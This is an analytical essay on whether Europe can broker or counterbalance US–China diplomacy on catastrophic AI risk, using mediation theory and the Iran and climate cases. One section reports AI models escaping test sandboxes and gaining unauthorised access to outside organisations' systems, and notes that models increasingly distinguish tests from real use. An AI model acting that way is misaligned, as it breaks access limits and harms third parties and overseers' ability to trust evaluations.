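# Europe as a Broker or Third Pole in US–China AI Safety Diplomacy

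## The risks, the two leading powers and Europe's position

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. An international agreement on the gravest dangers of those systems would therefore need both governments, which are strategic rivals and limit each other's access to technology. Europe has a far smaller AI industry and depends on technology that others control, but its governments regulate a large market and host many of the meetings at which states discuss AI. There is real dispute over whether they can help Washington and Beijing reach an agreement, or become powerful enough that both must take them into account.

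*Catastrophic AI risk* is the danger of very large-scale harm from advanced AI, such as help with biological weapons, major cyberattacks or loss of human control over AI systems. A *frontier model* is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time, so a frontier model of 2024 is an ordinary one by 2026. The terms usually appear together because dangerous abilities tend to show up first in the most capable models.

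The broadest survey of these dangers is *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the second edition of a work by more than 100 experts that governments launched at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The report sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, which includes biological weapons and cyberattacks; malfunctions, which include loss of control; and "systemic" effects, such as disruption of the labour market. The evidence is stronger for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. Security analyses by AI companies indicate that criminals and groups linked to states already use AI tools in cyberattacks. On biological weapons, several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help a novice. Testing has also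 become less reliable, since models more often distinguish a test from real use. The report calls the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma", in which governments risk locking in useless rules if they act early and suffering a disaster if they wait for proof.

### Why rivals might want an agreement

Two disclosures in the summer of 2026 made the cyber risk more concrete. On 21 July OpenAI (2026), the American developer of ChatGPT, disclosed that its models had got out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Its competitor Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three outside organisations.

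Neither case was a catastrophe. Anthropic attributes its own incidents mainly to a badly configured test, in which the models had false information about what they could reach, and it found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. This account calls for some caution because the company was describing its own mistake and published before an outside review. The delay in detection is harder to excuse, since the earliest of the three intrusions dated from April and Anthropic found them only in late July. The two organisations it managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

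Suppose that one of those networks had belonged to a Chinese ministry, and that its staff had noticed. They would have had to judge whether an American company had lost control of a test or the American state had attacked them. A government in that position has an obvious use for a line to the other capital and a rule about who must tell whom, and quickly. (The US and Chinese governments agreed on a direct line for AI emergencies in September 2026.)

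Misreading is one reason for states to want agreements. Another is that strict rules at home give poor protection against lax rules abroad. An engineered pathogen spreads regardless of which country's model helped to design it, and an AI agent that breaks into computers can do so from anywhere with a connection. A third reason is that each government may want both to hold back but refuse to do so alone. A government that makes its own companies slow down or spend heavily on safety bears the whole burden, while its rival shares the benefit and may take the lead. A mutual promise would solve this if each side could check that the other was keeping it, but the difficulty of checking is much of the reason such promises are hard to write.

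None of this guarantees that either side will see an agreement as in its interest. A power that expects to win the race may think a limit would give away its lead, while one that is behind may suspect the limit is meant to keep it there. The size of the gap between the two powers, and of their lead over everyone else, therefore affects what any third party could hope to do.

### Models and computing power

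The usual measure of who builds advanced AI is a count of "notable" models. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compiles the list by hand. A model can qualify by advancing the state of the art, being historically significant or being frequently cited, among other criteria. Each year, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) uses the list to count models by country. The April 2026 edition, *Research and Development* (2026), lists 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, five from South Korea and two from Europe, one French and one British.

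Some sources now give higher numbers. When European leaders met technology companies in Paris on 2 December 2026, the Spanish public broadcaster RTVE gave the count as 59 for the United States, 35 for China and two for Europe including Britain, in *Europa reivindica su papel en la inteligencia artificial*. The first two figures match Stanford HAI's current online summary, which has no European total. The European figure is the same as in the April edition. The rise in the US count from 50 to 59 need not mean that either count was wrong, because Epoch AI keeps adding older models to its list and the April edition froze the data on 12 February.

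These numbers are a rough measure. A model counts for a country if the paper that introduced it has at least one author at an institution there, so one model can count for more than one country. The list of notable models also includes many that were never close to the frontier. But no plausible correction would change the conclusion about Europe. OpenAI alone released 19 notable models in 2025, according to the April count.

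The gap between the United States and China depends on what one measures. In February 2025 a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek briefly matched the best American one, and in March 2026 the best American model was ahead by only 2.7 per cent, according to Stanford HAI. That figure is already old for this field, but it suggests why American officials have to take Chinese developers seriously.

The United States has far more computing power than China. Developers need enormous numbers of specialised chips to train a frontier model and run it for millions of users, so a country's stock of chips is a rough guide to what it could build next. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and estimates of domestic production to put 72 per cent of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including Chinese-made chips. All other countries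 share the remaining 18 per cent. RTVE gives Europe 5 per cent of world computing capacity, but does not explain its method well enough for a strict comparison with Epoch AI's figures.

In May 2025 Epoch AI similarly found that the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's large AI chip clusters and China had 15 per cent, while Germany and France, once leaders in scientific supercomputing, had marginal roles. The Chinese share is the least certain of these figures. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), the US central bank, treat such data on China as a lower bound because little information about Chinese computing centres is public. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that chips smuggled through 2025 make up roughly a third of China's computing power, but its range for the quantity smuggled runs from less than half the middle estimate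 to more than double.

Europe's share of the world's data centres overstates its control over AI computing. According to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, the European Union (EU), the United States and China together host over half of the world's most powerful data centres. Yet American and Chinese companies operate more than 90 per cent of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work. A data centre in Europe may therefore run on European electricity and fall under European law but belong to an American company.

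European politicians have become blunt about that dependence. Between 70 and 80 per cent of Europeans use American AI models, according to The National's *'Don't be a spectator'* (2026), a report on an employers' gathering in France in August. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, warned there of a "kill switch", meaning that whoever controls the leading models, infrastructure or components could cut Europeans off to coerce them. A recent example was the US administration's abrupt order that Anthropic restrict foreign access to its most advanced models. In Paris in December, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said that both the United States and China had restricted access to leading technologies over the past year, according to CursDeGuvernare's *8 companii europene din Franța, Germania și Țările de Jos*. The Commission's response so far includes a tender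 with €10 billion of public money for up to seven very large computing centres. Five American companies are expected to invest $450 billion in AI this year, according to The National.

Europe has some things that the United States and China need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the French company Mistral is one of the few developers outside the two leading powers that can claim to work near the frontier. ASML's monopoly is a different kind of asset from a model or a data centre, and its existence does not mean that European governments could use it for diplomacy.

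### Four actors called Europe

"Europe" can mean any of several governments with different powers. EU institutions act for the 27 member states where those states have given them authority. The Commission proposes EU laws, enforces many of them and runs trade policy, so it is the natural body to speak for Europe on market rules. The EU's founding treaties leave national security to the member states, and much of catastrophic AI risk is a matter of national security.

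Member states also act alone or in small groups. France is the most active. It hosted the third global AI summit in February 2025, and President Emmanuel Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, convened the December meeting in Paris, which von der Leyen attended. According to CursDeGuvernare, leaders from six of the 27 member states signed the closing pledge: France, the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden, Finland and Croatia. European AI initiatives often begin with a small group like this, so a diplomat in Beijing or Washington could reasonably wonder whom they bind.

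Britain left the EU in 2020, so EU law does not bind its government, and nothing it hosts or signs commits the EU. The British government convened the Bletchley Park summit, and its AI Security Institute, a state body that tests advanced models, provides part of the secretariat for the report by Bengio and colleagues. Switzerland never joined the EU. It is neutral and hosts a large United Nations presence in Geneva. According to Stanford HAI, Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI researchers and inventors per inhabitant in the world.

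International bodies already treat these as separate players. The expert panel that advised Bengio and colleagues had nominees from the EU, France, Germany, several other member states, Switzerland and Britain. This gives Europeans many seats but no single position. (The published list of nominating countries includes China but not the United States.) A claim that "Europe" has influence in Washington or a good reputation in Beijing may be true of only some of these actors, so it matters which one the claim is about.

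### What the EU's AI Act requires

Most of what AI companies do to manage catastrophic risk is voluntary. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and note that only a few jurisdictions have begun to turn such practices into legal duties. The EU is one of them. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates makers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", and presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The maker must notify the Commission, evaluate the model (including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour), assess and reduce the systemic risks it finds, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and intrusion. These duties have applied since August 2025. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a company that breaks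 them up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a detailed way to show that they comply. The Act covers any company that puts such a model on the EU market, including American and Chinese developers. It exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which include much of what the United States and China would most want to discuss.

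### Between the powers or beside them

European governments could use this mixture of law, market, meeting places and dependence in two ways. They could act as a *broker* between the United States and China, helping them reach or keep an agreement by hosting talks, proposing a text or applying pressure. Or they could form a *third pole*, an actor or coalition with enough power of its own that Washington and Beijing must adjust their policy to it. *Capability club*, a paper from the think tank European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), argues for a route towards the second role. The EU would lead a group of middle powers, states with real influence that do not lead frontier AI development, and its partners from outside the bloc would include Britain.

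A broker can be weak, as small neutral states have often been, provided that both sides will accept its help. A third pole needs chips, models, money or control over something that the other two cannot do without. Judging by the figures for models and computing, Europe is a long way from having the chips or the models. The two roles can also conflict. If Europe builds up its own power to resist American and Chinese pressure, it becomes a competitor with interests in the outcome, and the two powers are then less likely to ask it to mediate.

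## What a broker does, and the argument that Europe could be one

An interest in the outcome would make Europe a less natural mediator but would not rule it out, since very few mediators have been disinterested. Zartman and Touval (1985), in *International Mediation*, drew on eight cases, including the Soviet Union's mediation between India and Pakistan in 1966 and the humanitarian work of the Red Cross, and concluded that states mediate out of self-interest. Some want to end a quarrel that is hurting them, while others want influence or prestige. Middle-sized states have few other instruments, and offering to mediate can let them avoid taking sides when others press them to.

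A broker, or mediator, works with the consent of both adversaries and does not use force or try to make one of them win. It also has no power to decide, so the parties can reject its proposals, whereas parties who go to an arbitrator promise in advance to accept the verdict.

### Carrying messages, drafting and applying pressure

A broker's least demanding job is to carry messages. Two governments may each be ready to concede something but unable to say so first without looking weak. A broker can pass on one side's offer, or hold it until the other side matches it. Zartman and Touval compare a mediator in this role to a telephone wire. The broker needs access to both leaderships and a reputation for accurate reporting, but doesn't need money or military power.

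Hosting is close to this. A host offers a venue, sends the invitations and gives officials a reason to be in the same building, but leaves the terms to them. Bercovitch and Lee, who studied half a century of mediation attempts, class choosing the venue as a more active step, alongside structuring the agenda and controlling the timing. They have a point, since whoever draws up the agenda can influence whether rivals discuss catastrophic risk at all.

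Drafting takes more skill. Parties to a long dispute can become so tied to their public positions that neither can propose a compromise, or even think of one. A drafter (Zartman and Touval say "formulator") redefines the problem so that the parties can see a solution. In Rhodesia in the late 1970s, the white minority's party demanded a constitution to its liking, and the African nationalists of the Patriotic Front demanded a free and fair election. Lord Carrington, the British foreign secretary, conveyed the idea that one settlement could include both. A drafter has to know what each side could accept, which may be far from what it says in public. The drafter of an AI agreement would also have to understand AI, since a clause about testing models for dangerous abilities is worthless if the test does not work.

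A broker can also apply pressure, using its own resources to reward agreement or penalise refusal. Zartman and Touval call this role the "manipulator". Its leverage may come from the parties' own need for a way out, or from the broker's ability to shift its support towards or away from one side, for example through arms supplies or votes at the United Nations. It may also come from side payments, such as the economic aid that Henry Kissinger, as US secretary of state, offered to Rhodesia's white settlers.

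A broker can easily use up this kind of leverage. Cutting ties to punish a party removes a means of influencing it, and a reward has no further effect once given. Zartman and Touval conclude that most leverage comes from the parties' need for a solution they cannot get alone. A skilful broker can make them feel that need more sharply but cannot create it.

Bercovitch and Lee compared mediation strategies using data on 295 international conflicts from 1945 to 1995, of which 171 had some form of mediation, with 1,583 attempts in all. In general, "directive" strategies did better than milder ones, and the parties' trust in the mediator mattered a good deal. The finding does not show that a broker that can only host and draft would do worse, because the "directive" category combines substantive proposals, which such a broker could draft, with promises and ultimatums. The data also come from disputes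 in which someone was fighting or threatening to, and where a ceasefire counts as a success, which is rather different from reaching an agreement on AI between two countries at peace.

### Why a biased broker can succeed

Bercovitch and Lee define mediators as impartial. Zartman and Touval reject that requirement, and their examples are hard to dismiss. When Iranian revolutionaries held American embassy staff hostage, Washington accepted Algeria as the principal mediator because Algerian officials could reach people close to Ayatollah Khomeini. An impartial state without that access would have been of little use. A party wants a broker that can produce a good outcome, and one close to the other side may be able to "deliver" that side, meaning get its agreement.

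Another argument is about credibility. *Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd, 2003) develops it with a mathematical model of bargaining in which conflict arises because neither side knows how determined the other is. A mediator can help by telling one side that its opponent will fight and that it should therefore concede, but only if that side believes the mediator. A mediator that cares only about avoiding a fight has a reason to say this whether or not it is true. A mediator that favors the side it is advising is more convincing, because it would prefer that side not to have to concede.

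Zartman (2008), in *Bias, Prenegotiation and Leverage in Mediation*, also compares Switzerland and the United States in the dispute over the Falkland Islands. Switzerland was unbiased and made no progress. Argentina turned to the United States to bring the British to the table because the Americans were known to favour Britain.

But a biased broker that cannot or will not get its own side to agree is worse than useless, and one of Zartman's examples is the European Union. In the negotiations to reunite Cyprus, Turkey regarded the EU (correctly, in his view) as partial to the Greek side, and therefore expected it to help secure Greek Cypriot consent to a settlement. The EU did not, and Turkish suspicions grew. Greece was a member with a veto, and the EU had already granted Cyprus membership without requiring a settlement, so it had nothing left to offer. Four of the five cases Zartman discusses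 failed, and the Falklands mediation had only limited success, so they show more clearly what a broker lacked than what would have been enough.

This kind of bias concerns a broker's past ties, not its present conduct. Both sides still expect the broker to carry messages honestly and to look for terms that both can accept. If Europeans brought an American proposal to Beijing, Chinese officials would know that Europe was allied with the United States, but they might not mind. They would want to know whether the Europeans could get the United States to sign an agreement.

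### Ripe moments

Zartman (2000), in *Ripeness*, uses timing to explain why good proposals can go unused for years. A conflict is "ripe" for negotiation when both parties believe that they are in a painful deadlock they cannot win by escalating, and that a negotiated way out is possible. He calls the first condition a "mutually hurting stalemate". Ripeness is necessary for serious negotiations to begin but does not guarantee that they will, since someone still has to act on it.

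The American diplomat Chester Crocker spent years trying to get Cuban troops out of Angola and South African troops out of Namibia. By his account, the situation "ripened" in the second half of 1987. Heavy fighting over the following months ended in a draw, and both sides only then had reason to give up on winning.

No one is fighting over AI safety, so it is not obvious what would make a stalemate painful. But Zartman's definition includes expected pain as well as present pain. He cites South Africa between 1990 and 1994, where the parties negotiated because they saw a catastrophe coming, not because of the casualties they had already suffered. A narrowly avoided disaster can have the same effect. The theory's weakness is that the stalemate is defined by what leaders believe, so analysts may be tempted to call a moment ripe after the talks have succeeded. Zartman recommends looking for separate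 evidence, such as leaders saying that they cannot bear further escalation and that the other side is willing to deal. Analysts could apply this test to Washington and Beijing.

### Brokers, allies and poles

Europe's possible roles would lead it to act differently if the two powers were about to sign an agreement it disliked. A pure host would still provide the venue. A drafter would argue about the wording. An ally of the United States would ask whether the terms served American interests and, if they did, probably set aside its objections. A third pole could refuse to go along and make the agreement fail, or demand changes in return for its support.

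In practice, states mix these roles. The United States was both Britain's ally and a broker in the Falklands dispute. But an ally stops mediating when it ignores the other side's interests, and a pole that bargains for itself is a party to the negotiation. Europe took nearly all of these positions on Iran within 12 years.

### Iran, 2003–2015

In August 2002 an Iranian exile group exposed two secret nuclear sites in Iran. Iran had a right to civilian nuclear energy, but the process that enriches uranium for reactor fuel can also produce material for a bomb. The United States invaded Iraq the following March. France, Germany and Britain, which had disagreed about that war, then approached Tehran together. Chatham House notes that they did so partly to avert the risk of American military action. The three countries became known as the E3.

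France had originally wanted to go with Germany and Russia. According to *No EU, no Iran deal*, a study drawing on interviews with American and European decision-makers, the French chose Britain instead partly because it could provide a better link to Washington, one side of the dispute.

The three foreign ministers went to Tehran in October 2003. Iran agreed to suspend enrichment for a time and accept closer inspection, while the Europeans acknowledged its right to a peaceful programme and did not refer Iran to the UN Security Council. Other EU members resented the initiative. *European Diplomacy in the Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (Jessen, 2017), which makes wide use of leaked American cables, reports that Spain's foreign minister told an American official that her country and Poland would stand firm against a "directoire of three". In September 2004 the members endorsed the E3's lead on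 condition that Javier Solana, the EU's High Representative for foreign policy, joined the talks. The agreement with Iran that November was still between four national governments, and its text (EU, 2004) mentions Solana only as giving his "support".

Up to this point the Europeans were negotiating more than brokering, because they had their own demand that Iran give up enrichment. They held back their main offer until after the Iranian presidential election of 2005, which Western governments expected a moderate to win. Mahmoud Ahmadinejad won and rejected the offer.

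In 2006 the United States, Russia and China joined the European effort. The EU coordinated the group, and *No EU, no Iran deal* credits it with an important part in preventing vetoes in the Security Council. Over the next few years the Council passed several resolutions against Iran, without producing an agreement.

In 2010, two middle powers, Brazil and Turkey, persuaded Iran to send 1,200 kilograms of enriched uranium to Turkey in return for reactor fuel. The United States, Russia and France had backed a proposal for the same quantity the year before, and the Brazilians thought they were carrying out American aims. The State Department rejected the agreement. The United States was by then planning new sanctions, had almost won Russian and Chinese support for them, and no longer wanted the deal.

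The EU turned to pressure as well. In 2012 it banned imports of Iranian oil and gas, and the talks came to a standstill.

The way out came through Oman, where Sultan Qaboos, at President Obama's request, mediated between American and Iranian officials. They met there up to ten times after a first meeting in March 2013. The election that year of Hassan Rouhani, a pragmatist who had once been Iran's chief nuclear negotiator, sped up the talks, and an interim deal followed in November. A former American negotiator quoted in *No EU, no Iran deal* said the two governments had produced 95 per cent of it. They then gave it to Catherine Ashton, Solana's successor, who passed it to the rest of the group. The parties reached the final agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), on 14 July 2015, with the EU as chair of the commission that was to oversee it.

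Federica Mogherini, then High Representative, said that the Iran nuclear agreement was "mainly" thanks to the European team. Jessen tested that claim and found that the Europeans had not provided the main impetus. In the European Leadership Network's *Reflections on the JCPOA*, Ashton traces the agreement to painstaking work that began in 2003.

The 95 per cent figure covers only the interim deal and is the estimate of one participant with a reason to credit their own side. Even so, nobody seems to dispute that direct talks made the breakthrough. The best argument for Europe is that it kept negotiations going for ten years, so a recognised group was in place to endorse the result when two presidents were ready to deal. *No EU, no Iran deal* argues that both capitals approved the agreement because that group backed it. This is plausible, but impossible to prove from one case.

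It did not make the agreement last. Alcaro (2021) dates its undoing to May 2018, when President Trump withdrew the United States. *Nuclear Agreement*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports that European diplomats failed to create the conditions for an extension and that the Security Council reinstated the UN sanctions on 28 September 2025.

The Iran case is a flawed model for AI because only one country's nuclear programme was in question. The United States and China negotiated on the same side to restrain Iran, but in an AI agreement each would have to accept restraints on itself. The EU also had leverage over Iran because it could stop buying Iranian oil. A messenger was valuable because Washington and Tehran had no normal diplomatic relations, whereas American and Chinese leaders can talk directly. Compliance with an AI agreement would also be harder to check. International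 Atomic Energy Agency inspectors could weigh uranium and count centrifuges, but no agency has comparable access to AI developers, and nobody has agreed what inspectors should measure.

### Climate, from Copenhagen to Paris

Climate diplomacy is closer to AI diplomacy in that the United States and China both had to limit themselves. The EU went to the Copenhagen summit of December 2009 as the self-declared leader, but the United States settled the core of the final text with China, India, Brazil and South Africa, without the EU. According to the political scientists Bäckstrand and Elgström, the Europeans had brought a moral agenda and unrealistic expectations, and had failed to build coalitions that could narrow their differences with other countries.

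Two years later, at Durban, the EU did better. It sought out developing countries that also wanted a legally binding regime for all major emitters, and explored compromises with China and the United States, which could have blocked one. It could also bargain with its conditional pledge to extend its obligations under the Kyoto Protocol, the existing climate treaty. Bäckstrand and Elgström call the EU a "leadiator", meaning both a leader and a mediator. A leadiator wants a particular result, so it isn't neutral, and it works for that result by building a coalition and finding terms that the reluctant powers can accept.

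The Durban conference opened the negotiations that ended in Paris in December 2015. In November 2014, while those negotiations were still under way, Presidents Obama and Xi announced national targets together in Beijing, without a European broker. The United States would cut its emissions by 26 to 28 per cent from their 2005 level by 2025, and China's emissions would peak around 2030. Their announcement removed the old excuse that neither country would act before the other.

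European diplomats then tried to win over the other countries. At Paris, the EU joined dozens of African, Caribbean and Pacific states in the High Ambition Coalition. The United States joined before the summit ended, but China did not. Parker and Karlsson (2017) surveyed opinion at eight climate summits leading up to Paris. Respondents from outside the EU thought less of its leadership than Europeans did, but they still named it one of the main leaders, alongside China and the United States.

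The EU gave up some of its aims to make its comeback. Diez and von Lucke (2020), in *More commitment, wider recognition*, describe a shift from binding targets set from above towards shared leadership and more voluntary commitments. They regard the shift as vital for securing the Paris Agreement, but warn that it may hinder an effective solution. Parker and Bäckstrand, in *The European Union's Struggle for Climate Leadership at COP30 in Belém*, find the EU's climate diplomacy under pressure ten years after Paris.

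Washington and Beijing made their own arrangement, and Europe did real diplomatic work in helping to turn it into something nearly 200 governments could sign. Paris is therefore not a case of Europe brokering a deal between them. An AI agreement might one day need similar help, but that comes after the two powers have reached a deal.

The coalition at Paris also counted for more than a similar one would in AI. Every country emits greenhouse gases, so a large group of smaller states can affect the result, whereas almost all frontier models come from two countries. The EU was a large emitter and could offer cuts of its own, but it has few frontier models to restrain. A government that slows its AI companies may also fear that its rival will gain a sudden military advantage, which is not usually a worry for a government that falls behind on emissions cuts.

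### The argument for Europe in six premises

Supporters of a European role often run several claims together. Set out in order, the argument needs all of these:

1. A bargain exists that both Washington and Beijing prefer to having none.
2. They will not reach it, or will not keep it, unaided.
3. A third party can supply what is missing.
4. Europe can supply it.
5. Both governments will accept it from Europe.
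6. Europe can act as one.

The argument needs all six premises to hold, so its conclusion can be unlikely even if each premise is reasonable. If each were 80 per cent likely and independent of the rest, the chance that all six hold would be only about one in four. The premises are not independent, however, and how much each requires depends on the role Europe takes. Under premise 4, a host needs little more than a good venue and competent officials, a drafter needs technical knowledge, and a broker that applies pressure needs leverage over at least one of the two powers.

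Thomas Greminger, who heads the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), argues for premise 1 in GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026). He argues that no responsible country wants a catastrophe, and that rivals with opposed worldviews have cooperated before on the ozone layer, infectious disease and nuclear proliferation. He adds that even in the past two years states have agreed a UN convention against cybercrime. He proposes a modest "global compact" with shared definitions of extreme risks, minimum safeguards and a way to respond together. He does not propose a European broker, and his argument would apply equally well if the two powers worked without one.

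Franklin (2026), writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for a European role, together with other middle powers. The essay reaches premise 1 by asking what would happen if the United States won the AI race. Franklin argues that China would hurry to catch up, with less care than before, and that a safe American system would not fully protect against a dangerous Chinese one. If so, even the winner would have reason to want common limits.

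Franklin based premise 2 on the state of US–China relations in February 2026. American and Chinese officials had met on AI safety in Geneva in May 2024 with little result, and no formal talks had followed. The two governments have since agreed on their incident channel, so premise 2 needs a new defence. Mediation theory offers one that applies even when the parties are talking. Zartman and Touval note that governments also accept a mediator to save face when they make concessions, or because they hope the mediator will discourage the other side from breaking the agreement. Premise 2 covers keeping a bargain as well as reaching one, and a direct channel between the two governments does not ensure that they will keep it.

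Ebner, Jamal and colleagues (2026) address premise 3 in *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a student research project at Geneva's Graduate Institute. They surveyed and interviewed experts about informal diplomacy, which includes scientists, companies and civil society as well as officials. They concluded that cooperation is most feasible in the near term on less sensitive matters, such as a common classification of risks or a system for reporting incidents. These would give governments a shared vocabulary without requiring them to reveal technical secrets. This is work for a drafter, though not necessarily a European one. They suggest an international organisation to set standards, and their regional cases are Latin America and the African Union.

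On premise 4, Franklin argues that middle powers could make safety rules compulsory for every model sold or used on their territory, so that developers adopt them to reach the market. They could also set up high-level arrangements through which all sides prepare for AI incidents and agree on warning signs that would call for a change of course. The first approach is market pressure, and the second is closer to drafting. Jessen offers some support from the Iran case. He denies that Europeans drove that agreement, but he thinks the format in which the EU took part is promising and might be applied elsewhere.

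On premise 5, Franklin is much more confident about Beijing than Washington. Franklin sees the quarrel between Europe and the Trump administration, which came to a head over Greenland, as an opportunity for Europe in Beijing. Chinese officials had good reason to distrust a government like Britain's, which joined the AUKUS security pact with the United States and Australia in 2021, but a Europe at odds with Washington looks more independent. Franklin cites China's launch of an AI safety association around the Paris summit of February 2025 and a warm article about Europe's "pragmatic turn" in the Communist Party's *People's Daily*.

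The essay makes no such claim about Washington. Franklin calls American unwillingness a "major concern" and hopes to get around it by agreeing safeguards with China first. That might strengthen the Americans who want more caution, and a new administration after 2028 might join rules that other major powers had already accepted. This resembles the EU's approach at Durban, which was to build a coalition first and bring in the reluctant powers later. It differs from classic brokerage, in which the go-between works on both parties at once. It also reverses the theory of the biased mediator, under which Europe's closeness to Washington would make it useful to Beijing. Franklin expects Beijing to listen to Europe because that closeness has faded.

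Premise 6 gets the least attention. Franklin mostly writes of the EU, Britain and other middle powers as though they would naturally work together. In the Iran talks, the E3 moved quickly because they did not wait for the rest of the EU, and then had to bring in Solana to repair the damage. A small group of governments could probably act the same way on AI. But without the Commission, it could not use trade policy or the AI Act's fines, so it would have less leverage.

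## Whether Washington and Beijing need a go-between

Premises 1 and 2 are that the two powers share a possible bargain and that they cannot reach or keep it alone. The best evidence is what they have done without a go-between. American and Chinese officials have talked directly about AI since May 2024, with one long gap. By late November 2026 they had produced a few sentences about human control, a regular dialogue and the incident channel.

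### From Geneva to Beijing

The first US–China government talks devoted to AI took place in May 2024 in Geneva, a neutral city, but without a mediator. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the two delegations as poorly matched. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led a team of American technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says their aims also differed. Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing AI risks, while Beijing seemed to want another pillar for the wider relationship, as climate talks had been.

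That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Even specialists describe the commitment differently. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) calls it an agreement on preventing AI control over nuclear weapons decisions. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) adds that the two leaders agreed to avoid integrating AI into nuclear command and control systems. The second version is much wider, because an AI program that sorted radar signals for a human commander might violate it without violating the first.

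The two governments had planned further rounds after Geneva, but none followed. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers went more than two years without official talks on the subject. Xiao is deputy director of a security institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

President Trump and Xi Jinping restarted the talks when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported the Chinese foreign ministry's announcement that the two leaders had agreed to a dialogue between their governments. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, citing Reuters, noted that the two countries' trade negotiators were now the main coordinators on AI. They already met often, which made them a fairly stable channel. The commentary also predicted that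 the arrangement would pull the AI talks towards trade and export controls.

This helps to explain why the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, came to lead talks on AI safety. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, also met China's science minister, Yin Hejun, on the sidelines of a G20 meeting in North Carolina, according to Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety*. In early September, *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) described the coming session as the first official one of Trump's second term devoted exclusively to AI. The session had taken place by 24 September, when Xi was visiting Washington, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). At the time, Trump was publicly rejecting AI guardrails.

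No European government mediated any of this. For the bargains made so far, the first half of premise 2 is simply false.

### The incident channel and its missing details

The two governments published their September results within a day of each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are almost identical. Both governments announced a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House promised the next exchange "by November" and the Chinese State Council "in November".

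The visible difference between the two governments' texts is the name of the technology. The White House wrote "super intelligence" or "SI", Trump's preferred term, and said that both sides had agreed to use it. The Chinese government's English text uses "AI" throughout. The difference could matter if anyone had to apply the text, because AI researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human. If an ordinary AI agent got loose in a Chinese ministry's network, officials there would not want to argue about whether it was intelligent enough to be covered.

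Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither government has made clear how serious an incident must be before someone uses the channel, or what each would tell the other. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether an "incident" might be a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash, and who sits at each end of the channel.

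A reported near miss shows why the definition is difficult. HeadTopics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship* reports that a military analyst used a chatbot to assess a Chinese vessel and wrongly concluded that it was carrying nuclear materials. American aircraft were reportedly in the air to intercept the ship when someone caught the mistake. This second-hand account deserves some caution, although Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, also treats the danger as real. A definition built around runaway agents would leave the case out, because no model had escaped and no Chinese computer was involved. Yet the mistake may have brought the two countries closer to shooting than any laboratory accident has, and it is the kind a government would least like to report to its rival.

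More than six weeks later, in November, Bessent told an American audience that the two countries were still setting up the channel so that either could promptly warn the other of serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. His remarks come from *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, but he made them in public.

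### Three accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Accounts differ on what they agreed about AI.

The Chinese account is the most general. In Xinhua's English wording, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi proposed to Trump that they work together to prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control". The proposal does not mention weapons. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* adds that, according to the Chinese readout, both sides pledged greater cooperation on AI. The American government had not yet published its own account.

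Bessent went further on American television the next day. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he said the presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". He then said that SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The first rule would require a human to approve a drone's choice of target, or even the route of a supply truck, while the second might cover only the decision to launch an offensive.

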